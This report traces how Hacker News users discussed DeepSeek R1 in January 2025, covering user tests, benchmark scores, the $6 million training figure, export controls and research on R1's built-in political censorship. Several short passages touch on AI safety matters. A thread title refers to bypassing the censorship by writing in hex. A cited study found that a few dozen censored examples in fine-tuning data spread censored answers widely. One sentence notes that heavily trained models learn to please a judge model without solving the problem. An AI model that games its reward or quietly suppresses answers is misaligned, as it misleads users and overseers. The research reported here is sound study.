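# How Hacker News reacted to DeepSeek R1 in January 2025

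## What happened in January 2025 and where Hacker News discussed it

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Anyone could download and run R1's weights, or trained parameters. OpenAI had not released the weights of o1, the reasoning model DeepSeek compared R1 to. Over the next ten days, the story expanded to include Nvidia's share price, American export controls and OpenAI's business. Users of Hacker News, a technology forum that the startup investor Y Combinator owns and funds, discussed it at every stage.

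### How Hacker News works

Users submit links or questions, and other users vote them up. Each submission has its own page of comments, called a thread, where replies sit indented under the comment they answer. Hacker News explains in its FAQ that it ranks stories by dividing their points by a power of the time since submission, and that it ranks the comments within a thread the same way. An older investigation, *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), put numbers to the rule:

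$$\text{score} = \frac{(\text{votes} - 1)^{0.8}}{(\text{age in hours} + 2)^{1.8}} \times \text{penalties}$$

Age has a larger exponent than points in the ranking formula, so even popular stories eventually fall. The R1 release had 567 points five hours after meetpateltech submitted it. By this formula, a day-old story would have needed nearly 11,000 points to match its rank. When the forum discusses a subject for a week, the discussion is therefore spread across separate threads.

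Besides votes and age, a story's rank can be affected by user flags, software that demotes "overheated discussions", and moderators. In 2013 the penalty for controversial stories began at 40 comments; Hacker News confirms that it still runs such software but gives no threshold. Moderators also bury reposts as duplicates, which concentrates discussion in a few large threads, and they link those threads to one another. For example, *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia* had a link at the top to a "related ongoing thread" on the fall in Nvidia's shares. Threads close to new comments after two weeks. According to the FAQ, the forum's staff are editorially independent of Y Combinator.

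The FAQ has no figures on who the users are, so the best clues are what commenters disclose about themselves. In the thread that meetpateltech started, reissbaker was a co-founder of a service that hosts open models, and simonw was trying smaller models related to R1 with his own command-line tool. tkgally rarely wrote code and had been testing models on the grammar of long Japanese texts. A commenter in the Nvidia thread drew on experience with computer networking in the late 1980s. Many participants, then, had technical experience, though not necessarily in training language models, and hardly any showed credentials.

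### What DeepSeek had released

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general language model it had released the month before. DeepSeek (2024) reported that V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek first used V3's base model to make an experimental model called R1-Zero, and this step drew most of the technical excitement. According to DeepSeek-AI's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model produced 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding or logic, and simple rules scored each answer. An accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known solution or, for code, whether the program passed a set of tests. A format reward, which counted equally, depended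 on whether the model had put its reasoning between the designated tags.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer *i* earns reward *r*, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where *G* is the number of answers in the group. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and leave the format reward aside. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the first kind more likely and the second kind less so. No human has to grade the reasoning. DeepSeek also avoided using a second neural network as the judge for these tasks, because a model under heavy training tends to find ways of pleasing such a judge without solving the problem.

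In the revised paper, R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer, with more checking and backtracking. But they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model did poorly at writing and general questions.

DeepSeek built R1 to fix R1-Zero's problems, and its training involved more than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. It sampled answers from the resulting model and fine-tuned on the good ones, along with data from outside reasoning, such as writing. It then ran a second round of reinforcement learning, using separate reward models to score helpfulness and safety on general requests. R1-Zero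 was the model trained only on rewards for correct answers and correct format, though R1 was commonly described that way at the time.

DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside the two large ones. It made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on R1's outputs. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and people often mistook these distilled models for R1 itself. On release day, the commenter ozgune called the release "three separate announcements" in one.

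DeepSeek (2025) released the code and models under the MIT License, a short, permissive software licence, and invited users to "Distill & commercialize freely!" The licence allowed modification, commercial use and the training of other models on R1's outputs. It did not require DeepSeek to publish its training data. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, called the models "(nearly) open source" because DeepSeek had not published a reproducible way to generate the weights from scratch. "Open weights" describes the release more exactly than "open source".

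### The sequence of events

- **25–26 December 2024.** DeepSeek uploaded V3's weights without documentation and published the paper a day later, as the developer Simon Willison, the simonw of the forum, noted in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* (2024).
- **20 January 2025.** DeepSeek released R1, R1-Zero and the distilled models, and opened R1 to the public through its website and programming interface.
- **21 January.** OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American AI data centres.
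- **27 January.** By this date DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store. Nvidia lost about $589 billion of market value in the day, by the count in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*.
- **29 January.** Hacker News took up OpenAI's statement that it had evidence of DeepSeek using its models to train a competitor. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published an essay on DeepSeek and export controls, the US rules limiting which advanced chips may go to China.

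The Stargate announcement came one day after R1, and commenters soon compared its $500 billion figure with the small sums that DeepSeek had reported spending on training.

### The main threads

The figures below were recorded at different stages of each thread. Several vote counts come from *Stay Up-to-Date on the Most Popular Stories and Discussions* (2025), a daily list of the forum's top stories that shows the date but not the hour. A dash marks a missing figure.

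| Thread | Date | Points | Comments | When recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 20 January | 567, then 852 | 116 | Points at five hours and in that day's listing; comments in an early copy |
| *DeepSeek-R1: Incentivizing Reasoning Capability in LLMs via RL* | 25 January | 276 | – | 25 January |
| *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia* | About 27 January | – | – | – |
| *Nvidia's $589B DeepSeek rout* | About 27 January | – | 574 | While the thread was still running |
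| *OpenAI says it has evidence DeepSeek used its model to train competitor* | 29 January | 288, then 747 | 1,632 | First points figure on 29 January; the others later, undated |
| *An analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* | 29 January | 287 | – | 29 January |
| *On DeepSeek and export controls* | 29 January | 150 | 184 | Undated |
| *Bypass DeepSeek censorship by speaking in hex* | 31 January | 172 | – | 31 January |

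These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the threads. The paper's 276 points, for example, were counted early, before its thread came first the next day in *DeepSeek-R1 enhances LLM reasoning with RL* (2025), Hacker News Highlights' recap of the day's top ten posts. Points also don't measure agreement. The forum asks users to vote for stories they find intellectually interesting, so someone could vote for the thread on OpenAI's accusation whether they believed the accusation or found it absurd.

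Counting comments for and against DeepSeek would not reliably measure opinion on Hacker News, because commenters are self-selected, a few of them post many times in one thread, and readers cannot see how many points a comment has. Some participants also doubted that all the enthusiasm was genuine. In the thread on the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, deiznof suspected "bot marketing", and evertedsphere replied that influencers seizing on the topic of the day were enough to explain it, though neither could prove it.

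Threads are much better evidence of which arguments people made and what answers they got than of how many readers agreed. On release day, in the *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) thread, wrasee argued that DeepSeek was cheap because it followed research that richer companies had paid for. In reply, byefruit listed DeepSeek's own inventions in V2 and V3, including a way of compressing the model's working memory. wrasee then granted that DeepSeek was a capable competitor but held to the narrower claim that it had borrowed heavily. The exchange shows that both the objection and a specific answer to it were in circulation on the first day.

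### From running the model to money and geopolitics

The release thread began with people trying the models. Willison ran a compressed, 8.54-gigabyte copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation and asked it for a joke about a pelican and a walrus who run a tea room. He called the joke "rubbish" and the visible reasoning "fascinating". Others asked whether the same model would run on a Mac mini, how R1 compared with o1 on puzzles, and which companies would host it without keeping customers' data.

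Yet commenters were already making the economic and political arguments on the first day, a week before the selloff. In the *DeepSeek-R1* release thread, qqqult marvelled that a company backed by a modest hedge fund could compete with OpenAI's "infinite budget". jstummbillig replied that software has no built-in moat, meaning no lasting protection from competitors, and called this a daunting prospect for developers and investors. sschueller took R1 as a sign that new American chip restrictions would backfire.

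By 25 January, Hacker News users were discussing both the model and what it meant for investors. In the *DeepSeek-R1* paper thread, they traded results from coding problems and argued over what the model refused to discuss. The podcaster and writer swyx posted links to three independent attempts to reproduce the training, and crocowhile wrote that DeepSeek had shown that hardware was no moat and that investors with any sense would already have popped the bubble. Nvidia's shares fell two days later, and the argument continued in a separate thread, *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*. The leading comment there recalled how better video compression, more than faster networks, had made internet video possible.

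Still, readers remained interested in the technical side. In the *Stay Up-to-Date* listing for 29 January, the thread on OpenAI's accusation had 288 votes and the analysis of R1-Zero and R1 had 287, both well below the 912 for a post praising the text editor Sublime Text. The leading topic changed over the week mostly because people submitted different news. In the 31 January listing, OpenAI's new o3-mini model led with 389 votes, well ahead of the DeepSeek thread on evading censorship.

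Other forums discussed DeepSeek later. MetaFilter, a general-interest site, opened its thread *How small Chinese AI start-up DeepSeek shocked Silicon Valley* (2025) on 25 January, and an early comment there began "Wish I understood any of the tech being discussed." *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, a commentary on the app's climb, attributed the surge in downloads to the news only then reaching most people.

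*Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) gives firmer evidence of the delay. The study collected posts on the social network that mentioned DeepSeek from 17 groups of users between 1 January and 1 March 2025. The AI research, general AI topics, computer science and engineering groups showed a small rise soon after 20 January, while the groups further from the subject stayed largely flat until the 27th.

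Huynh and colleagues chose 27 January as the peak of mainstream attention before fitting their model, based on app-store rankings, the market's reaction and press coverage. In ten of the eleven groups with enough data for a reliable fit, posting activity peaked between 1.3 and 1.6 days after that date, around 28 January. The release thread on Hacker News had collected its 852 points eight days earlier.

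## Trying the model: how good it was and what it refused to say

Hacker News users began posting their own test results within hours of R1's release. Most asked a model a few questions and described the answers. Tests that small are weak evidence of which model is best overall, but they revealed failures that benchmark averages don't show.

### Jokes, letters and Japanese grammar

Willison ran one of the first tests in the thread that meetpateltech started, asking for a joke about a pelican and a walrus. widdershins noticed that the small distilled model's reasoning contained a usable pun on "krill" and "kill" that didn't appear in the joke. HarHarVeryFunny argued that humour depends on surprise, which makes it almost the opposite of logic. Willison agreed that jokes were "an incredibly unfair test" and said he ran them because he enjoyed the results.

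byteknight asked a small model how many r's there are in "strawberry", a standard trick question. The model spelled the word out and counted three. It then wrote that this couldn't be right, counted again, and after many rounds settled on two. Several commenters blamed the fact that language models process tokens instead of single letters. That explains why the question is hard, but not this failure, since the model had already separated the letters and counted them correctly. ein0p reported that the 32-billion and 70-billion-parameter distilled models got the answer right.

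tkgally ran a more careful comparison. Over the previous two weeks, tkgally had tried o1, an earlier DeepSeek reasoning model and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on long Japanese texts, the *New York Times* word puzzle Connections and the editing of an already polished English passage. o1 had been clearly the best and DeepSeek the weakest. When tkgally repeated the tests with R1, it did much better and no longer gave obviously misguided analyses or invented solutions, though it still trailed o1. tkgally added that the sample was small and the ratings partly subjective.

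Other tests favoured R1. msoad asked for five odd numbers spelled without the letter "e". There are none, and R1 gave that answer after 84 seconds, while o1 pro, the more expensive version of o1, took 5 minutes and 42 seconds. parsimo2010 used the first problem from the 2024 Putnam exam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, because it was probably too recent to be in any model's training data. The problem asks for which positive integers *n* the equation

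$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$$

has a solution in positive integers. By parsimo2010's account, R1 solved it on the first try, and o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all failed.

### Why the results clashed

Five days later, the thread on the *DeepSeek-R1* paper opened with a much stronger claim from resters, who wrote that R1 was better than Claude 3.5, o1 pro and Gemini, and "simply smarter". AndyNemmity tried it because of that comment and found it nowhere near as good as Claude and no better than OpenAI's models.

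hmottestad gave enough detail to show how both could be sincere. R1 failed to configure an automated website build that o1 pro got right the first time. Both models failed a question about comparing text quickly in Java, though R1 came somewhat closer. Both solved a problem with the build tool Maven, and R1 explained the fix better. F7F7F7 had the opposite experience with a larger job, restructuring existing code: R1 stayed consistent as the conversation grew, while o1 pro drifted.

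Luck alone could produce many of these disagreements. Suppose two equally good models each have a 50% chance of solving any given task. Over three tasks, they will get different scores about 69% of the time, so most people who tried three tasks would end up preferring one model. DeepSeek reduced this problem in its benchmark tests by sampling between 4 and 64 answers per question and averaging the results.

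Performance also depended on the task, as the scores in DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, show. All figures are percentages, and a dash means the paper gives no score for that test.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Distilled Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 | 16.0 | 50.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Self-contained coding problems | 65.9 | 63.4 | 38.9 | 39.6 |
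| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 | 65.0 | 49.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing issues in real software | 49.2 | 48.9 | 50.8 | – |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 | 45.3 | – |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 | 28.4 | – |

In DeepSeek's paper, R1 and o1 scored about the same on mathematics and self-contained coding problems, far above Claude. Claude scored slightly higher than both on real software issues. Someone who used models mainly to maintain a codebase could therefore prefer Claude, as AndyNemmity did, while R1 would impress someone with a hard logic problem. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had done little reinforcement learning on engineering tasks. It took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, and the paper has no scores for o1 pro. The paper supports tkgally's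 cautious verdict better than resters's.

Some people tested R1 through other companies' software. bboygravity used it in Kagi Assistant, a paid service that offers several models, and thought it far worse than Claude. larrysalibra, also using Kagi, got better suggestions for Rust programming libraries from R1 than from Claude or GPT. progbits objected that the newest model would naturally know the newest libraries. Etheryte had found that Kagi's web search made every model less reliable and suggested turning it off. freehorse had seen the same problem in another product and suspected that irrelevant search results were the cause.

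littlestymaar offered another explanation, that Kagi might be running one of the distilled models. bboygravity accepted this at once: "it has to be the wrong version as it's really not good." But SparkyMcUnicorn checked Kagi's documentation and found that it used the full-size model. The mix-up was common enough that it had become a convenient excuse for any bad result.

Elsewhere, people did confuse the distilled models with R1 itself. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, listed the distilled models under the name "deepseek-r1". The commenter whimsicalism called this lying, and yetanotherjosh replied that Ollama's page did describe them as distilled from R1 and based on Llama and Qwen. Few people could run the full 671-billion-parameter model themselves, so reports of running R1 on a laptop were nearly always about one of the distilled models.

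The distilled models also had confusing scores. On release day, pizza correctly observed that the 8-billion-parameter Llama version beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on every benchmark in DeepSeek's table except GPQA. noodletheworld promised to eat a hat if the model turned out to be more than slightly better than others of its size, and qeternity took the result as a sign of what was wrong with benchmarks. Users' tests supported the sceptics, at least outside mathematics. In the paper thread, magicalhippo found that the 8B model followed instructions poorly and reasoned its way to a wrong answer on a question that ordinary Llama 8B got mostly right. However, the 7B Qwen version was much better than the original Qwen at mathematical word problems, the kind of task DeepSeek had measured.

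### The visible chain of thought

Even people with mixed results often liked reading R1's reasoning, or chain of thought. DeepSeek showed all of it, while OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's. One commenter, neom, was paying for ChatGPT Pro but had switched to DeepSeek's free chat because the reasoning made answers easier to "debug". When the reasoning showed that R1 was going to soften a reply, neom could tell it not to in the next message. Another commenter, govideo, used the reasoning to learn about the subject, improve prompts and judge how far to trust an answer.

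Others found it tiresome. singularity2001 disliked the "childish style" and filler words, and FridgeSeal said the model went round in circles before producing a half-hearted summary.

Some also doubted that R1's written reasoning was a true record of how it reached its answer. On release day, laweijfmvo asked why anyone should assume it was more than an imitation of how a person would explain their reasoning. The tests gave some grounds for caution, since hmottestad saw the right solution to the website problem in R1's reasoning, followed by a wrong answer, and the strawberry model had done much the same. The text was still useful for finding mistakes, because it showed hmottestad that R1 had come across the solution and dropped it, which a summary might well have left out.

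### Suspicions about the praise

deiznof's suspicion of "bot marketing" rested on style: headlines such as "Deepseek KILLED ChatGPT!" did not seem organic. evertedsphere, who blamed influencers instead, pointed out that they had hyped a string of other models and papers in the preceding weeks. DeepSeek made better material than those because it came with a rivalry between China and the United States, export controls and a small company against rich ones. raincole thought that many people simply disliked American executives.

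One accusation was aimed at dutchbookmaker, who wrote that R1 had solved a problem that neither o1 nor Claude could. Shocka1 pointed out that the account was seven days old and asked for the prompt. The account's age proves little, since news this big brings new users, and dutchbookmaker also discussed property rights and American high-speed rail in the thread, which would be odd for a promotional bot. Asking for the prompt was more useful, because it matters much less who posted a test if other people can rerun it.

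### What R1 refused to say

Commenters started asking about Tiananmen Square on the first day. The user cols asked DeepSeek's hosted chat about it several times and got the same refusal each time, while a question about the Uyghurs produced a long defence of government policy in Xinjiang. The Hong Kong Free Press also found that the chatbot echoed Beijing's position when asked about the 2019 Hong Kong protests and Taiwan's status. Global Voices republished these tests in *'Let's talk about something else'* (2025).

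Commenters in the *DeepSeek-R1* paper thread argued about where the censorship came from. csomar asked the hosted chat about Tiananmen, and the model wrote a long account of what had happened. Then the text disappeared, replaced by a suggestion to talk about mathematics, coding and logic instead. csomar concluded that DeepSeek was censoring the website but not the model. But when csomar ran a copy of the model at home, it also refused to answer.

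Other home tests conflicted. tyfon got detailed answers from the 32B and 70B distilled models and also blamed the website for the refusals. Espressosaurus got a flat refusal from the 70B model, and tyfon then mentioned giving the models custom standing instructions. arnaudsm saw refusals or false answers most of the time from every version on Ollama, but thot_experiment got a full account from the 32B. Rewording a question or running it again could change the answer. blackeyeblitzar concluded that there was nothing yet "beyond anecdotal examples".

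*DeepSeek-R1*, the paper the commenters were discussing, shows that DeepSeek had trained some refusals into the weights. R1 scored 63.7% on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, below V3's 68.0%. DeepSeek explained that R1 tended to refuse certain questions after reinforcement learning for safety, and that it could have scored over 70% without this step. DeepSeek didn't say which questions R1 refused.

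The restriction sometimes appeared in R1's reasoning. Willison (2025) quoted a passage that Jon Keegan had seen R1 produce: "I can't reference external reports critical of China." A filter that only deleted finished answers from a website would not produce such a sentence. In *Auditing AI Bias*, Rager and Bau (2025) used DeepSeek's replies about Tiananmen to argue that outsiders need to examine models' internal reasoning.

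### Measuring the censorship

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, later studied R1's censorship systematically. They wanted prompts that R1 censored and other companies' models did not. They began with 1,965 articles deleted from the Chinese internet and saved by the news organisation China Digital Times, and drew 96 sensitive topics from them. They gathered questions on these topics from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. Then they removed every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, gave the rest to R1, and kept the 10,030 that it censored.

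R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of these cases. In the other 97.3%, it skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. Hacker News users, who mostly looked for refusals, would have missed much of this.

To measure how often R1 censors, the researchers wrote a separate set of 30 questions on each of the 96 topics. They couldn't use the 10,030 prompts for this because they had kept only the ones R1 censored. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. The rate was lowest for the Great Leap Forward, at about 67%. The topics were already known to be sensitive in China, so these figures don't measure how often R1 censors in ordinary use.

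Naseh and colleagues also gave the 10,030 prompts to DeepSeek's other models. V3 censored 13.4% of them, nearly all with stock answers. The six distilled models censored between 0.15% and 0.30%, mostly prompts about Tiananmen. The researchers had chosen the prompts for R1's behaviour, so V3 may well censor others that the study did not include. Still, the gap is large and consistent with DeepSeek's statement that the refusals came from R1's later training.

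The results for the distilled models explain much of the conflict between the home tests. These models answered nearly everything that R1 would not, but the main exception was Tiananmen, the one subject that nearly everybody tried. A few examples in the training data may have been enough to cause that exception. When the researchers added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a 1,000-example training set, the resulting model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about it.

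Both sides of the argument on Hacker News were therefore partly right. The answer that csomar saw disappear suggests that the website had a filter, but R1's weights were also censored. Downloading the model avoided only the filter, though it also let other people try to remove the censorship in the weights. The search company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics, and its version showed none of the study's patterns of censorship on the 10,030 prompts.

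### Were American models any different?

resters answered complaints about censorship by saying that all models had politically motivated filters, and that it mattered more what a model said about one's own government. audunw called this a false equivalence. A Western model would discuss the Trail of Tears, the forced removal of Native Americans from their land, while a Chinese one would act as if some events had never happened.

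Commenters' evidence of censorship in American models was mixed. buyucu said that ChatGPT had refused to say how many civilians Israel had killed in Gaza. BenChoopao asked the same question and got an estimate of about 7,000. A reply called that far too low, but the model had not refused to answer. gonzan pointed out that Western models refused to write erotica and DeepSeek did not, though that restriction is not really political.

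It is hard to compare R1's refusals with those of other models. In an early test, Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing language models, put together 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, and R1 refused 1,156 of them, or 85%. But when Naseh and colleagues gave those 1,156 prompts to OpenAI's o3-mini-high, it refused about 83%. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful that happened to involve China, so most models would have refused them. The later study therefore removed anything that American models flagged.

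After that filtering, thousands of questions remained that R1 censored and the American models had not flagged, which supports audunw's view on Chinese politics. The researchers did not search for political questions that R1 answers and American models avoid, so resters's broader claim is still untested.

rwyinuse asked why a programmer should care about any of this. Why would someone using a model to write code mind how it answered political questions? One reply was that refusals get in programmers' way too, and that ChatGPT could balk at a harmless request because it contained the word "hacking". The Taiwan experiment gives rwyinuse some support. Adding the censored answers left scores in mathematics and science largely unchanged. But as the number of them rose, the model more often skipped its reasoning on unrelated questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Those answers were not necessarily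 wrong, yet the habit had spread well beyond Taiwan.

### A harsher reception on Reddit

By one measure, Reddit's reaction looks much worse. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, used a language model to classify the sentiment of Reddit posts about AI systems before and after major releases. In the 25 days after R1 came out, the share of positive posts about DeepSeek's models was 8.1 percentage points lower than in the 25 days before, and the share of negative posts was 16 points higher. This was the largest negative shift of any release they analysed, ahead of GPT-5, for which the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 points.

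Rahimzadeh and colleagues traced most of the negative posts to errors, downtime and access problems as new users overwhelmed DeepSeek's service, rather than to disappointment with R1's answers. Other negative posts complained about censorship, while posts comparing R1 with other models were often admiring. The number of posts also rose from 119 to 2,253, so most of the people complaining in February had not been posting in early January, and the shift in sentiment doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

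Hacker News users ran into the same outages. When resters told bboygravity to forget Kagi and try R1 on DeepSeek's own site, bboygravity got a server error and replied, "Still not impressed :P". But many others were running distilled models at home or using the full model through another company's servers, so they could keep testing while DeepSeek's site was down.

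## Reading the technical reports: the $6 million figure and the export controls

Commenters repeatedly brought up DeepSeek's training cost, usually rounded to $5 million or $6 million. The number came from a table in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published almost a month before R1. It was the price of renting chips for one training run of V3.

### What the $5.576 million covered

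DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and counted the cost in GPU hours, meaning one chip running for one hour. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

$$2{,}788{,}000 \text{ hours} \times 2 \text{ dollars per hour} = 5{,}576{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

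With all 2,048 chips running without a break, that is about 57 days.

DeepSeek wrote in the same passage that the total left out its earlier research and its experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries, and renting chips for two months costs far less than buying them. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei estimated that 50,000 chips of this generation cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have cost about $41 million.

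Many people also attributed the number to the wrong model. One commenter in the *DeepSeek-R1* paper thread gave R1's cost as "allegedly 5 millions", though the V3 report has no figure for R1 and its table covers only V3's own training. The two models are hard to separate because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model and had used an earlier R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning.

### The comparison with Stargate

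In the same thread, a commenter argued that if a Chinese company could match American quality at a 99% discount, the $500 billion Stargate plan was really worth $5 billion. Several people replied that the comparison was wrong because Stargate's money was for data centres that would run models as well as train them, and the same machines could serve many models over several years. One suggested comparing R1's development cost with o1's instead. Another commenter did so, using an outside estimate of $100 million for o1, and calculated that R1 was about 95% cheaper.

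The objectors were right about the comparison. Stargate's $500 billion was also still only planned spending. Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified*, noted Elon Musk's statement that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. But correcting the comparison didn't settle whether American companies were building too much. One commenter pointed out that the big cloud companies had already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips, buildings and power plants because they expected AI to need them.

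A fairer comparison is with another company's training run. Meta used 30.84 million GPU hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, and had the better H100 chip. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), V3 performed as well as the Llama model or better. An elevenfold difference in GPU hours is remarkable, but it is far smaller than the ratio between $6 million and $500 billion.

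### Whether the number was believable

Some commenters doubted the low figure, in part because they suspected DeepSeek of training on OpenAI's outputs. The research group Epoch AI checked it with a standard rule of thumb, which multiplies the parameters used for each token by the number of tokens and then by six:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

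The chips had to run at only about 23% of their top speed to do that much computing in the time DeepSeek reported. Epoch AI therefore thought the cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) later reached a similar result with its own formulas, which predicted 2.5 million GPU hours, compared with the reported 2.8 million.

Both checks relied on V3's size and the reported 14.8 trillion training tokens. Anyone who downloads V3 can confirm its size, but, as Amodei pointed out, outsiders can't confirm the number of tokens. If DeepSeek had used twice as many, the run would have cost about twice as much. Epoch AI considered 14.8 trillion normal for a model this large, so the figure is plausible.

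*DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), called the $6 million headline wrong because it left out most of DeepSeek's spending. The analysts estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history and had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two used them for trading, research and training. The analysts added that one of V3's main innovations had taken a whole team several months.

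R1's own cost came out only in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 and training R1 took 41,000, for a total of $294,000 at $2 an hour. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper has the same breakdown.

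In January, Epoch AI had estimated the cost at about $1 million, and warned that it had to guess some of the settings. For example, it assumed 64 answers per question, while DeepSeek had used 16. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek left the figure out of the original paper because it would reveal how many chips the company had. The figure DeepSeek eventually published was small, and the work it covered needed only 512 chips.

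News coverage then repeated January's mistake with a smaller number. The headline of CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* presented the cost of the last step as the total. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the $294,000 was in addition to the roughly $6 million for the base model.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
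|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | Chip rental for V3's final training | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| $294,000 | Chip rental for turning V3's base model into R1-Zero and R1 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Over $500 million | DeepSeek's investment in chips | Estimate by Patel and colleagues |
| About $1.6 billion | All of DeepSeek's servers | Estimate by Patel and colleagues |

All four amounts could be correct at once. Someone who already had V3's design, data and code could have repeated the training for about $6 million, but DeepSeek had to pay for the research first.

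### How DeepSeek came to use the H800

The United States first restricted AI chip sales to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800 to stay within the limits. The H800 computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. For one common operation, Epoch AI put the speeds at about 100 gigabytes a second for the H800 and 225 for the H100.

The H800 was legal to export for about a year. Gregory C. Allen told Congress in written testimony that, according to former officials, the government had understood the problem by December 2022 but did not block the chip until October 2023. Nobody has published exact H800 sales, but Nvidia's total sales to China over those 12 months exceeded $9 billion.

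Slow links were a particular problem for V3 because it is a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and each token goes to eight of them. DeepSeek spread the experts across many chips, so each token's data had to travel between chips. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing. Epoch AI calculated that delivering the tokens to their experts could have taken more than 11 days over the links between machines, not counting the return trip or the other half of each training step.

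DeepSeek had its chips compute and exchange data at the same time. It also sent each token to at most four machines, each with eight chips. A token's data crossed the slow connection to each machine once, then moved between the chips inside over links about three times as fast. On every H800, DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units for this traffic and wrote some of their instructions in PTX, a lower-level language than CUDA, Nvidia's usual programming system.

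DeepSeek saved more time by doing most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover only a narrow range of values, so one very large number can ruin the precision of all the others that share its scale. DeepSeek gave each small group of values its own scale, regularly moved running totals into a more precise format, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of what the usual format produced.

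Commenters often listed V3's compressed key-value memory among these measures. As a model generates text, it stores "keys" and "values" for the earlier text to avoid recomputing them. DeepSeek's method compresses this stored data, though one commenter mistakenly said it compresses the model's weights. Patel and colleagues put the reduction at about 93%. The compression mostly makes the finished model cheaper to run and does little about slow links during training.

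PTX got more attention than it deserved. One commenter thought that bypassing much of CUDA showed a way out of dependence on Nvidia, and another quoted an article that called DeepSeek's reserved processing units "impossible to do in CUDA". kristjansson objected that people were overrating the point. Someone replying in a thread on Nvidia's selloff said that CUDA could do it perfectly well and that all the major companies already put some PTX in their code. The V3 report supports the objectors. It mentions PTX as one detail of the communication system, where it reduced interference with the chip's other work. PTX is also Nvidia's own language, so code written in it still depends on Nvidia.

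### Whether the controls had failed

On release day, sschueller commented that chip restrictions would backfire. Nine days later, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) similarly argued that the rules might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Many Hacker News users told the same story with admiration, describing a small team that made up for a shortage of good chips with clever programming.

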